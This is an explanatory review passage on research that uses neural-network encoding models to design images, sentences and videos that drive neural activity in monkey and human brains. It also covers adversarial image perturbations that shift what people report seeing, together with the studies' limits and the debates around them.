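In ordinary viewing, every eye movement brings a different part of the scene to the centre of vision. To imitate this while the monkeys still held their gaze on the dot, Gaziv and colleagues cut eight separate pieces from each of twelve casual smartphone photos of everyday scenes. They showed the pieces from each photo one after another for about 180 milliseconds each, with gaps of 20 milliseconds, so each sequence lasted 1.6 seconds.

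The researchers tried to reproduce a picture of the MIT logo in neural activity. Showing the whole logo at once would have taken 91 sites, far more than were reliable, so they split it into 11 columns and used each column as a separate target pattern for the same six sites. For every scene, the monkey saw the original sequence and 11 altered ones, one for each column. When the researchers averaged the changes in activity over the images and placed the 11 results side by side, the logo was clearly recognizable.

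The logo therefore never existed in the monkey's brain all at once. The result does show that the method can produce eleven different patterns on demand, which is a harder test than raising activity at one site. The intended effect was 2.9σ, nearly as strong as the 3.2σ achieved with unrelated photographs in random order.

The computer had advance information about which piece of the scene would appear and where. For a person looking freely at a screen, a designer would have to predict or track their gaze and have a suitable change ready for each place they looked. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that the incoming image must be available early enough to compute each change. They suggest that augmented-reality glasses with very short delays, or any screen, could deliver the changes.

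### Why one overlay doesn't work for every picture

A fixed overlay would be much easier to use. One faint pattern, added to everything on a screen or printed on lenses, would affect the viewer without anyone needing to know what the viewer was looking at. Gaziv and colleagues tested this idea in their model by penalizing the search for changing different photographs in different ways. As they increased the penalty, the changes became more alike and the predicted size of the intended effect shrank to zero.

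This is probably because the effect of a pixel change depends on the rest of the picture. For example, a neuron might fire when the two halves of an image differ in brightness, whichever half is brighter. Brightening the left half would raise its firing if the left were already brighter and lower it if the right were. Over a large set of photographs, these gains and losses would cancel. A fixed overlay would work equally well on every photograph only if neurons simply added up pixel values, which IT neurons are far from doing.

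This finding suggests that the simplest covert methods, such as a permanent screen tint, wouldn't have precise effects on chosen neurons. That is only a prediction, because the researchers didn't show fixed overlays to the monkeys. It's also less of an obstacle for anyone who controls the pictures themselves, since they have time to alter each stored photograph or film frame individually.

They also used the model to test ordinary photo editing. Seven enhancement effects built in Adobe Photoshop, many of which adapt to the individual photograph, generally produced much weaker predicted changes in the intended direction and larger side effects. The comparison is a little unfair because Photoshop's filters aren't designed to target neurons, but it suggests that everyday retouching wouldn't produce such patterns by accident.

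### Where the model fell short

The model predicted that raising a site's activity would be easier than lowering it, so the researchers concentrated on raising it. They compared the two only in the model, on ten photographs and seven sites. Lowering activity may be harder because a firing rate can't fall below zero and many sites fire only modestly to a typical photograph, which would leave less room to lower it.

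The images' effects were also weaker and less precise than the model predicted. The measured side effect was about 1σ, at least twice the limit that the search had set for the predicted side effect. Gaziv and colleagues consider three explanations: each animal's visual system has its own peculiarities, the network is a flawed model of any monkey's visual system, or the recordings didn't establish the link between network and neurons precisely enough.

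They examined the third with a simulated monkey whose "neurons" were units of the same network they used as their model, so only the fitted link could be wrong. Even when they fitted the link to over a million photographs, as many as the standard ImageNet collection contains, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times worse than predicted. More recording time alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap. The result is also consistent with Wang and colleagues' theory that a search amplifies small errors in the fitted weights.

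Accuracy also varied between experiments, depending largely on the animal and on how reliable its recording sites were. Each model was fitted to one animal's neurons, and the experiments did not test whether images designed for one monkey would shift the same pattern of activity in another. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* offers some indirect evidence on transfer, from a test that used models of human fMRI responses rather than actual brains. Image changes designed on standard networks had little effect on other models, while those designed on robust networks carried over better, though their effect was weaker than on the original model.

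Side effects were measured only at the recorded sites, so the alterations may have shifted many other neurons. Gaziv and colleagues say their results apply most safely to small groups of neurons, and that changing an internal state such as mood or attention may require taking all of IT into account.

### What the monkeys saw

The monkeys only had to keep their eyes near the dot. The experiments didn't measure perception or behavior, so they don't show how many of the alterations, if any, the monkeys noticed. The phrase "possibly imperceptible" in the paper's abstract is based on how the altered photographs look and on earlier findings that IT is sensitive to small changes. The detection test by Guo and colleagues used different images, so it doesn't show whether these alterations are perceptible.

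*Targeted perturbations*, by other researchers, instead describes the stimuli from both MIT experiments as "perceptible". In its pilot test, people could not detect noise with a budget of 5. But changes designed on robust networks had to be considerably larger than those designed on standard networks to reach the same predicted effect, and they visibly altered the content. Changes aimed at a face-selective region, for example, made an image look more or less like a face. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network, so the robustness that makes their changes work on real neurons may also make those changes easier to see.

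Altering an image could change what a viewer sees even if nobody notices the alteration. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv et al. (2023) used small alterations of this kind to shift the category that people reported seeing in a picture. The 2025 experiments could have produced similar shifts in the monkeys without anyone knowing.

In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained macaques to report when their IT cortex had been stimulated directly with pulses of light. A similar task with altered photographs could show whether a monkey notices a 2.7σ shift caused by an image it sees.

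## Images, sentences and videos built to drive human brain regions

Researchers can rarely place electrodes in a person's brain, so experiments on people mostly use fMRI. The target then is a region of interest, a brain area chosen in advance that contains many thousands of neurons, and the usual aim is to raise its average response:

S(x) = (S₁(x) + S₂(x) + … + Sₙ(x)) / n

Here Sᵢ(x) is the predicted response of voxel i to the stimulus x, and n is the number of voxels in the region.

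Targeting a region's average response doesn't determine its pattern of activity, because many patterns produce the same average. In a region of three voxels, responses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 average 0.5, and so do three responses of 0.5. Each voxel also pools all the neurons in a cube of tissue two or three millimetres wide, so some can fire faster while others fire more slowly without changing the signal. Averaged signals therefore can't provide the site-by-site precision that Gaziv and colleagues measured in monkeys.

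But regions have an advantage over neurons for influencing strangers, because a stimulus designed on one group of people can target the same region in another group. A single neuron in one brain has no exact counterpart in another, whereas most people have an area that responds strongly to faces, in roughly the same place. A short scan with pictures of faces, bodies, words and scenes is usually enough to find such areas.

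### Pictures for face, body and word areas

In *Modulating human brain responses via optimal natural image selection*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) ran two fMRI experiments with the same six participants. They targeted part of the fusiform face area (FFA), the extrastriate body area (EBA) and part of the visual word form area, which responds to written words.

The researchers built their encoding models from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight other people had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. They fitted a model to each person's data and averaged the predictions to make a group model. For each target area, they used the group model to pick two sets of 40 photographs from a pool of 72,000, one with the highest predicted responses and one with predicted responses close to average. They also made two matching sets of synthetic images with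 NeuroGen, a program that adjusts the input to an image generator until the predicted response reaches the desired level.

In all three target areas, the images chosen or made for a high response produced significantly more activity than the average ones. Gu and colleagues report significance tests for each area but no overall percentage gain, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the results in monkeys. They suggest that their control was weaker than in monkeys partly because they had to compute every image in advance. *MindPilot* (2026) instead describes a closed loop that uses EEG.

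In the main target areas, the synthetic images did not beat the best photographs, so a good search through existing pictures worked at least as well as generating new ones. There was no significant difference in the face and body areas. Photographs did better in the word area, probably because the generator produced objects that normally carry text, such as bottles and watches, without legible writing. Synthetic images did beat photographs in two neighbouring areas, one for faces and one for bodies, but photographs did better in two others.

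The group model was built from eight people's data and worked on six others, a kind of transfer the monkey experiments didn't test. The optimized images had a stronger effect in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately. People also differed a good deal in which images produced the strongest responses. The correlation between two participants' responses to the same images ranged from 0 to 0.35.

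Gu and colleagues therefore tried personal models in the second experiment. They fitted one to each participant using 384 images from the first experiment, about 2% of the data available for each person in the original dataset. Each participant then saw images optimized for their own face area, for other participants' face areas and for the group. In the targeted part of the FFA, personal synthetic images did no better than group ones, and their advantage over images optimized for other participants wasn't significant. Personal images did produce stronger responses in some face areas further along the visual pathway, which they hadn't been designed for. The researchers made 25 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Eight were significant, and chance alone would produce only one or two, so some of the differences are probably real. When the researchers used photographs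 instead of synthetic images, selecting them for each person brought no gain.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, tested transfer to new people more directly. They synthesized images for five brain regions using predictions averaged across four people, then showed the images to four different people. Three of the regions, including the FFA and EBA, responded significantly more strongly to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. This shows that an image can favour one region over another in a new person's brain, but because the comparison images were also synthetic, it doesn't show that the image produces a stronger response than an ordinary photograph of a face or a body.

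Researchers have also targeted regions outside the visual areas. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory as Gu and colleagues, describes images meant to raise activity in one region while lowering it in another. The researchers checked these images against a second encoding model. They also made images aimed at the amygdala and showed them to new participants in a scanner, and measured activity changed in line with the predictions.

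### Editing a photograph to raise or lower a region

Later image methods use diffusion models, networks that make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. BrainDiVE, which Andrew Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradients of an encoding model to steer this process towards a picture with a high predicted response. García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrainACTIV* that every BrainDiVE picture starts from different noise, so two pictures made for the same region also differ in ways unrelated to the region. Their method starts from a real photograph, so each result can be compared with the original.

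BrainACTIV works in four steps.

1. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns the photograph into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which mainly represents what the picture shows.
2. Using existing brain scans, the researchers fit a weight to each number in the embedding to predict the region's response. Together, the weights define a direction. Moving the embedding in that direction raises the predicted response, and moving it the opposite way lowers it.
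3. The program rotates the photograph's embedding part of the way towards the chosen direction. A setting called α determines how far, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way).
4. A diffusion model draws a new picture from the rotated embedding. It starts from a partly noised copy of the photograph instead of pure noise, so much of the original layout survives.

The geometry is simple. If θ is the angle between the embedding and the direction that raises the response, then

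predicted response = L · cos θ + b

where L is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow, and b is a constant. Suppose L is 2, b is 0 and the photograph starts at 90 degrees to the target direction. Its predicted response is 2 × cos 90° = 0. Rotating it halfway, to 45 degrees, raises the prediction to about 1.4, and rotating it all the way raises it to 2. The actual picture may fall short of this, because the diffusion model has to turn the numbers back into an image.

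Edits that raise the predicted response of the FFA add faces to the picture, and edits that lower it add landscapes. Raising the predicted response of the EBA adds body parts, and raising that of the place-selective areas adds buildings and rooms. García Cerdas and colleagues found that the predicted response changed more when the program departed further from the original photograph. A person who saw both versions would easily notice the difference, whereas the changes that Gaziv and colleagues made for monkeys were faint.

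García Cerdas and colleagues tested the edited pictures only on encoding models, which learned from scans of eight people looking at ordinary photographs, so the work does not show that the pictures change activity in a living brain. When they tested the edits on one person's model, they used a direction derived from the other seven people. They also checked the results on two encoding models that worked differently from the one that guided the editing, which makes it less likely that the edits only exploited one model's errors. But all of the models learned from the same scans, so they may share some errors.

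### Sentences that drive the language network

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tested their stimuli on new people. They targeted the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to spoken, written and signed language. These areas respond so similarly that the researchers treated them as one.

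Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in the scanner, covering a wide range of topics and styles. The researchers averaged the network's response to each sentence across the five readers, then fitted an encoding model to these averages using the internal activations of GPT2-XL, an early large language model. On sentences held back from fitting, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.38. Noise in the recordings limited any model to a correlation of about 0.56.

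The team used the model to score about 1.8 million existing sentences from nine collections of text. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses, called "drive" sentences, and the 250 with the lowest, called "suppress" sentences. One of the drive sentences was "Turin loves me not, nor will." The suppress sentences were mostly plain statements, such as "We were sitting on the couch."

Three new participants read the drive and suppress sentences, mixed at random with the original 1,000 sentences. Compared with the original sentences, the drive sentences raised the response by 85.7% and the suppress sentences lowered it by 97.5%. Four more participants read the sentences in blocks of a single kind, a more traditional design. In this group, the drive sentences raised the response by 12.9%, less than a sixth of the earlier effect, and the suppress sentences lowered it by 56.6%. With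 so few people, it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the design, the analysis or the participants.

These percentages describe changes in a small signal. If an ordinary sentence raised the fMRI signal by 0.2%, a drive sentence in the first test would raise it by about 0.37% and a suppress sentence by 0.005%. The suppress sentence doesn't shut the network down, because its neurons remain active even when the signal is at its resting level. The shifts were about 0.27 standard deviations up and 0.29 down, relative to the spread of responses to single sentences. Much of that spread is scanner noise, so the shifts are larger relative to the real differences between sentences. But a single reading of a drive sentence would often produce a lower measured response than an ordinary sentence.

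The experiment is still strong evidence of transfer, since both the sentences and the people were new to the model. Transfer probably depends on how similarly people's brains respond to the same sentence. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that about 31% of the variation in the averaged responses came from the sentences in the left side of the language network, and close to zero in the default mode network, which is active when people recall their own past. If a sentence has no consistent effect on a network across readers, a model trained on some readers can't find sentences that will reliably drive that network in others.

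The team also tried using gradients to turn random sentences into optimized ones. In two participants, the sentences meant to increase the response raised it by 57%, but those meant to suppress it failed. Many of the results resembled lists of words, which the encoding model had never seen in training, so optimized text shares this weakness with optimized images.

### Surprise and well-formedness

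To find out what made the drive sentences effective, Tuckute and colleagues looked at 11 properties of the sentences. One was surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

The researchers used GPT2-XL to calculate each sentence's surprisal, a measure of how improbable it was. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Among the original 1,000 sentences, surprisal and the network's response correlated at 0.30.

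For the other properties, the team recruited 3,600 people online to rate the sentences. Less grammatical and less plausible sentences tended to produce stronger responses, but the strongest came from sentences in the middle of the scale, which were odd yet still recognizable as language. Ordinary sentences and near-nonsense both produced weaker responses. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a string of words must resemble normal language enough to engage the network, and that beyond this threshold the response grows as the string gets harder to process. The Turin sentence fits this account because its grammar is unusual but a reader can make sense of it.

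### Generative causal testing

The language network responds to almost any text, but some smaller areas respond to particular topics. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) use a language model to work out which topic drives a given area and then to write text that tests the answer.

1. Three people listen to 20 hours of stories in the scanner, and the researchers fit an encoding model to each voxel.
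2. For a chosen voxel, they run a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words through its model and collect the phrases with the highest predicted responses.
3. A language model summarizes these phrases in a short explanation, such as "food preparation".
4. A language model writes a story in which each paragraph focuses on the explanation for a different voxel.
5. The same three people read the story in the scanner. If an explanation is right, its voxel should respond more to its own paragraph than to the others.

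The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 responded more to the paragraph designed for them, and the average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimated maximum for most voxels was between 0.4 and 0.7, so the stories produced roughly 30% to 50% of the possible increase. The failures seem to have come mainly from the encoding models. The paragraphs worked better for voxels where encoding models built on two different language models made similar predictions about which phrases would produce the strongest responses.

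Driving one region without its neighbours was harder. The retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area all respond to places, and paragraphs written for any one of them at first drove all three. The researchers then looked for explanations that would separate the three areas, and succeeded for two. Location names selectively drove the retrosplenial cortex, and descriptions of unappetizing food selectively drove the parahippocampal place area. Text about spatial positions and directions, meant for the occipital place area, still drove all three. Within the language network, the researchers found no text that drove one area while suppressing the rest.

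This is almost certainly the Microsoft work that reached the news in July 2026. Microsoft Research's blog post *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026) announced on June 25 that *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the paper. A week later, *Digital Journal* published Wallis's *Op-Ed* (2026) under a headline about Microsoft's AI writing text "to activate regions of your brain". The research was nearly two years old by then. The blog post overstates one result. It reports that the method "teased the three apart", but the paper describes success with only two of the place areas.

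The phrase "your brain" also goes further than the evidence, because the researchers designed each set of stories for a person who had already spent 20 hours in a scanner and tested it on that same person. The text itself is ordinary, and the method adds only the knowledge of which subject to choose. Once it has identified food preparation as the subject that drives a voxel, any competent writer could produce a suitable paragraph, and cookbooks presumably activate the same tissue.

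### Evolving a video

*NEvo*, a method published in July 2026, extends the search to video. It uses a genetic algorithm, as Ponce and colleagues did with monkeys, but it scores videos with an encoding model instead of recordings from live neurons. One round works as follows.

1. Each candidate is a text prompt made of separate choices, such as the subject, the lighting, the mood and the movement of the camera. These choices are its genes. A candidate might be "two dancers, warm light, slow zoom".
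2. A generator turns each prompt into a picture or a two-second video.
3. The encoding model predicts the response of every voxel in the target region, and the average is the candidate's score.
4. The top 30% of the candidates, or six out of 20, become parents.
5. New candidates combine the genes of two parents. Crossing the dancers with "a crowd, dim light, fast pan" might give "a crowd, warm light, slow zoom". Each gene then has a one-in-five chance of being replaced at random.

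The search has two stages because videos take much longer to generate than pictures. The program first tries 400 still pictures and keeps the best. It then uses that picture as the opening frame and tries 200 ways of making it move.

The resulting videos match what neuroscientists already know about each region. Those for the FFA contain faces, those for a motion area called MT contain strong, coherent movement, and those for part of the superior temporal sulcus contain people interacting. In one test, the videos all started from the same frame, which showed two stacked discs of modelling clay. In the videos optimized for the superior temporal sulcus, the discs developed face-like features and interacted, while in those for MT they mostly slid and oscillated.

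Predicted responses to the videos were near the top of the range for a large collection of real clips. They were also higher than the predictions for the opening frame alone, especially in MT. Videos made with BrainDiVE in the same setting had predicted responses below those for an average real clip. This suggests that searching over descriptions works better for video than following gradients, at least with these models.

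All of these activations are predictions from an encoding model, and the experiments didn't include any people watching the new videos. The same model guided the search and graded the results, so the scores couldn't reveal its errors. *NEvo* calls for tests with human viewers. Its encoding model covers only vision, unlike TRIBE v2.

### What higher activity implies about experience

Knowing that a stimulus reliably raises activity in a brain region is not enough to tell what the person is thinking or feeling. For example, the drive sentences raised activity in the language network because they were difficult to process, and there is no reason to think that they persuaded anyone.

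Persuasive writing may, if anything, reduce activity in the language network. Tuckute and colleagues found weaker responses to sentences that raters considered familiar, positive or easy to picture, which are qualities that advertisers usually want in a slogan. How exciting a sentence was made no difference once the researchers had accounted for surprisal. Slogans written to maximize activity in the language network would be confusing. Readers also immediately understand some sentences that produce little activity, such as one about sitting on a couch.

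Inferring a mental state from a brain region's activity alone is called reverse inference, and it can be wrong because a region can be active for many reasons. Suppose a region is active in 80% of the moments when a person is afraid and in 30% of all other moments, and that the person is afraid 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, the region is active in 40 of the 50 fearful ones and in 285 of the 950 others. The person is therefore afraid in only 40 of the 325 moments when the region is active, or about 12%. A designer could double the region's activity and still have little reason to think the viewer was afraid.

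Text about unappetizing food drove the parahippocampal place area, so someone who saw only the scan might have concluded that the person was reading about a building or a landscape.

Brain activity is more informative when a region responds to a narrow range of things and researchers also know what the person was looking at. If a picture activates the face area and plainly contains a face, the viewer very likely sees a face, but researchers could have concluded that from the picture alone. When the picture seems to show one thing and brain activity suggests another, it is uncertain what the viewer sees, so researchers have to ask. They have tested the effects of adversarial images this way.

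## Adversarial images that change what people report seeing

In the basic experiment, researchers take a photograph of a dog, compute a small change that makes a neural network label it "cat", and ask people what they see. Early studies found that such changes barely affected people. In a later study, the changes switched most of people's answers, largely because they were designed on robust networks. The results also depend on how long people look, how much the picture changes and which answers the researchers offer.

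### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. A rapid series of random black-and-white patterns immediately followed each picture to limit how long the brain could process it. Participants then pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People make some mistakes under these conditions even with unaltered photographs, which makes a small increase in errors easier to detect.

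The researchers couldn't compute a gradient for a human brain, so they designed each change to fool ten networks at once. An image that fools many networks is more likely to fool one not used in the design, an effect called transfer. They also blurred each network's input away from the centre of the picture, as the eye does. They limited the change in any pixel value to 32 of the 255 brightness levels. A change of that size is visible on a screen, but people with unlimited time could generally still name the animal.

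Any noise can make a picture harder to recognize, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version changes the photograph by the same amount but no longer lines up with the animal's ears or outline. On two networks that were not used to design the perturbations, the originals succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

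People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". People chose the answer favoured by the perturbation more often than chance, which shows that the perturbations did more than degrade the picture. This bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

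Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing may protect people because it gives feedback connections in the brain time to act. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made more errors on the perturbed pictures (13.5%) than on the flipped controls (8.9%). The researchers acknowledge that these large perturbations may simply have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see.

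### Two versions of the same photograph

If a clear photograph of a dog stays on the screen, people will say "dog" even with a faint pattern over it, so asking them what they see can't reveal a weak influence. In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues instead showed two versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given category. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't use the object to choose between them. The pictures stayed up until the participant chose. Someone unaffected by the perturbations would pick each version half the time.

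The researchers ran three experiments with different pairs.

1. In the first, 389 people might see two versions of a cat photograph, one perturbed to raise a network's confidence in "cat" and the other to lower it. They chose the version that the network favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance.
2. In the second, 396 people might see an omelette perturbed towards "cat" next to the same omelette with that perturbation flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
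3. In the third, 389 people might see an omelette perturbed towards "cat" next to one perturbed towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which looked more like a cat and others which looked more like a truck. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

The perturbations could have produced the first result merely by sharpening or blurring the cat. The second experiment matched the amount of change, but the unflipped perturbations made pictures look more distorted. A further test indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis. The third experiment gives the strongest evidence because the same two pictures produced different choices depending on the question, which a general preference for the sharper or stranger picture can't explain. However, asking which omelette looks more like a cat is odd, and people may have interpreted the question in different ways.

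The effect is reliable but small. If the perturbation decided one choice in ten and people guessed at random on the rest, they would choose the predicted version 55% of the time (10% + 45%), which is close to the averages in these experiments. In the third experiment, when no pixel value could change by more than 2 levels, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to design the perturbations made it on 85.3%.

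People also made few errors when they classified single pictures directly, even at the largest limit, 16 levels. A person can find one picture of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still recognize it as an omelette. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams, which both included Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, raise the possibility that similar changes could alter how trustworthy a politician looks, but neither team tested that kind of judgment.

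### Robust networks produce much larger effects

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs in ways that changed most people's answers about what they showed. Their paper, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, is the first version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no pattern after it, and participants then chose the best description from nine options: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

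The team made some changes meant to move the answer from the original category to any other, and some meant to move it to a particular new category. They designed both kinds on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on robust versions of the same network.

With a pixel budget of 30 and the best robust network, about 90% of reports no longer named the original category. When the change had a specific target, people chose that target 60% of the time. Random guessing among nine answers would give 11%, and people looking at a clear photograph of something else would choose the target even less often. Changes designed on the ordinary network disrupted people's answers very weakly and didn't steer them towards the target. Blending the photograph with a random picture from the target category, within the same budget, had no effect.

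The disruption was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on an extremely short glimpse, although the team didn't test unlimited viewing. The method also worked on ordinary pictures from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time. A single graphics processor can produce 100 altered images in under five minutes.

Making the network more robust didn't always make it better at steering people. The researchers trained versions to withstand perturbations with budgets of 1, 3 and 10, and the version trained with a budget of 3 steered people most efficiently. People still needed a change about twice as large as a similar network did to show the same disruption.

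The budget of 30 isn't directly comparable with the limit of 16 that Veerabadran and colleagues used. Their limit applied to each pixel value separately, so none could change by more than 16 brightness levels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo limited the total change across the image, using the same sum-of-squares measure that Guo and colleagues used for monkeys.

A whole-image budget of 30 allows every pixel value to change by roughly 20 brightness levels if the change is spread evenly. The search could also concentrate the change by turning 300 pixels from black to white and leaving the other 99.4% of the picture alone. A limit of 16 levels per pixel value would rule out such large changes.

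Moving every pixel value by 16 levels would use a whole-image budget of about 24. The strongest perturbations in the two experiments therefore change the images by broadly similar amounts. The difference in their effects is due more to the networks, the freedom to concentrate the change in parts of the image, and the questions people answered than to the total amount of change. For comparison, two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on this scale.

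### Images designed on monkey neurons

A model of neurons can also guide the search for adversarial images. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues recorded from 22 face-selective neurons in a macaque's IT cortex and fitted a neural network to their responses. They then altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces produce.

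People recruited online saw each picture for one second and had up to four seconds to answer. At the largest change tested, they classified 64% of the altered human faces as monkey faces. The designers used no human data to fit the neurons, so information from one monkey's brain helped produce images that changed what people reported. This is a form of transfer across species, but the task was a simple choice between two kinds of face.

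The effect on the monkeys' own neurons was weaker. Yuan and colleagues trained a program to tell human from monkey faces using neural recordings from two monkeys, and it classified only 19% of the same altered pictures as monkey faces. Images designed to fool an ensemble of ordinary networks had essentially no effect on either the neurons or the people.

Simply blending the picture towards a real example worked better than the neuron model for two tasks, turning monkey faces into human ones and turning random noise into a face. The blends succeeded with people 77% and 94% of the time, respectively.

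Yuan and colleagues used a different measure of change, the average squared change in brightness levels. It had to reach 750 before people took half of the human faces for monkey faces, but only 2.1 before ordinary networks did. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, but squaring exaggerates the gap. The typical change per value was about 27 brightness levels for people and 1.5 for the networks.

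### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can make sense of images designed without human vision in mind. They told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel".

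When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. Most participants also did better than chance on altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and patterns like television static. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine classification overlap more than adversarial images had suggested.

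Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine. In one test, participants chose from 48 labels, and Zhou and Firestone counted about 90% of participants as agreeing with the machine above chance. But a participant could qualify by matching the machine on two of 48 pictures, and by the same method 45% of blindfolded people would seem to agree with it. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on more than half.

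Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the unrelated wrong answers with more plausible ones. For example, a network called a picture of a bright orange curve "volcano", which is an easy match when the alternatives are unrelated. The new alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain a similar shape. Across ten pictures, agreement with the network's labels fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with the more plausible ones, where chance was 25%. They also generated new static-like images that networks classified confidently, and people agreed with the labels no more often than chance.

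Both teams' findings can be true. People detect colours and shapes that these images share with the machine's label, but those features usually fit many other labels too. All these images came from attacks on ordinary networks. Such attacks also failed to steer people in the experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo.

The criticism still matters for the later work, because every experiment in this line of research gives people a fixed list of answers. The robust-network experiment offered the same nine animals for every target, and these are fairly close alternatives. But the list had no option for a dog with some cat-like features, so anyone who saw that had to pick one animal. The 60% figure would probably be lower if people could have described the picture in their own words.

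### Images that divide robust networks

In November 2026, Tal Golan's group at Ben-Gurion University published *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), a more severe test of whether robust networks categorize pictures as people do. The group used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks disagreed. For example, one network might be confident that a picture showed a lion while the other was confident it showed a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

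The four networks used to generate the pictures matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer from the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, so the poor match didn't come from people being unsure.

Whenever a person agreed with one network in a pair, they disagreed with the other, so the average agreement across the four networks had to be 50%. The design could still show whether one network did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated a network that categorized pictures as people do, and it matched the simulated answers more than 85% of the time, a rate none of the real networks came close to.

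Seventeen other robust networks, which the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures, better show how closely robust networks match people in general. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%, while two randomly chosen people agreed 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore share a good deal with human vision, but each also makes its own errors, which a search can find and exploit.

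This doesn't contradict the large effects that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo measured. Using a network to change a person's answer only requires one small change to one photograph that affects both the network and the person, even if the network classifies many other pictures differently from people. Robust training also makes a network's answers stable close to natural photographs, but it doesn't train the network on where "lion" should end and "race car" begin among the strange in-between shapes that an image generator can produce.

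The studies also used different networks. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained to withstand a change of up to 4 levels in each pixel value. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained their best network with a limit on the total change across the image, and they report that networks trained with a limit on each pixel value steered people significantly less well.

Other evidence supports a partial match between people and networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that people's accuracy on a set of optimized images correlated with the accuracy of every robust network tested, but of only some ordinary networks.

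The November study does rule out treating a robust network's confidence as proof that people will see the intended thing. Optimizing an image against one network may exploit that network's errors, much as a search on a poor model of a neuron amplifies the model's mistakes, so only a test on people can show whether they see what the designer intended.

### Fooled, or seeing what is there?

A viewer may report seeing a cat after a computer alters a photograph of a dog. If the alteration added a cat's ears and muzzle, the viewer may be describing the picture correctly. The change is then like skilled retouching and doesn't reveal a flaw in human vision.

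Elsayed and colleagues had a reasonable answer to this objection. People with unlimited time still recognized the original animal, so the wrong answers in brief glimpses were mistakes by human standards. Elsayed and colleagues warned that anyone claiming to fool people without a time limit would need a standard other than human labels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo count an answer as changed when it differs from the label of the original photograph, which doesn't establish whether the new answer is wrong for the altered image.

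Some of their results suggest that people were responding to recognizable content. When the team aimed images at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, the robust network often combined recognizable features of both animals. Robust networks probably succeed because they draw something closer to the target animal, using fewer pixels than a human artist would need.

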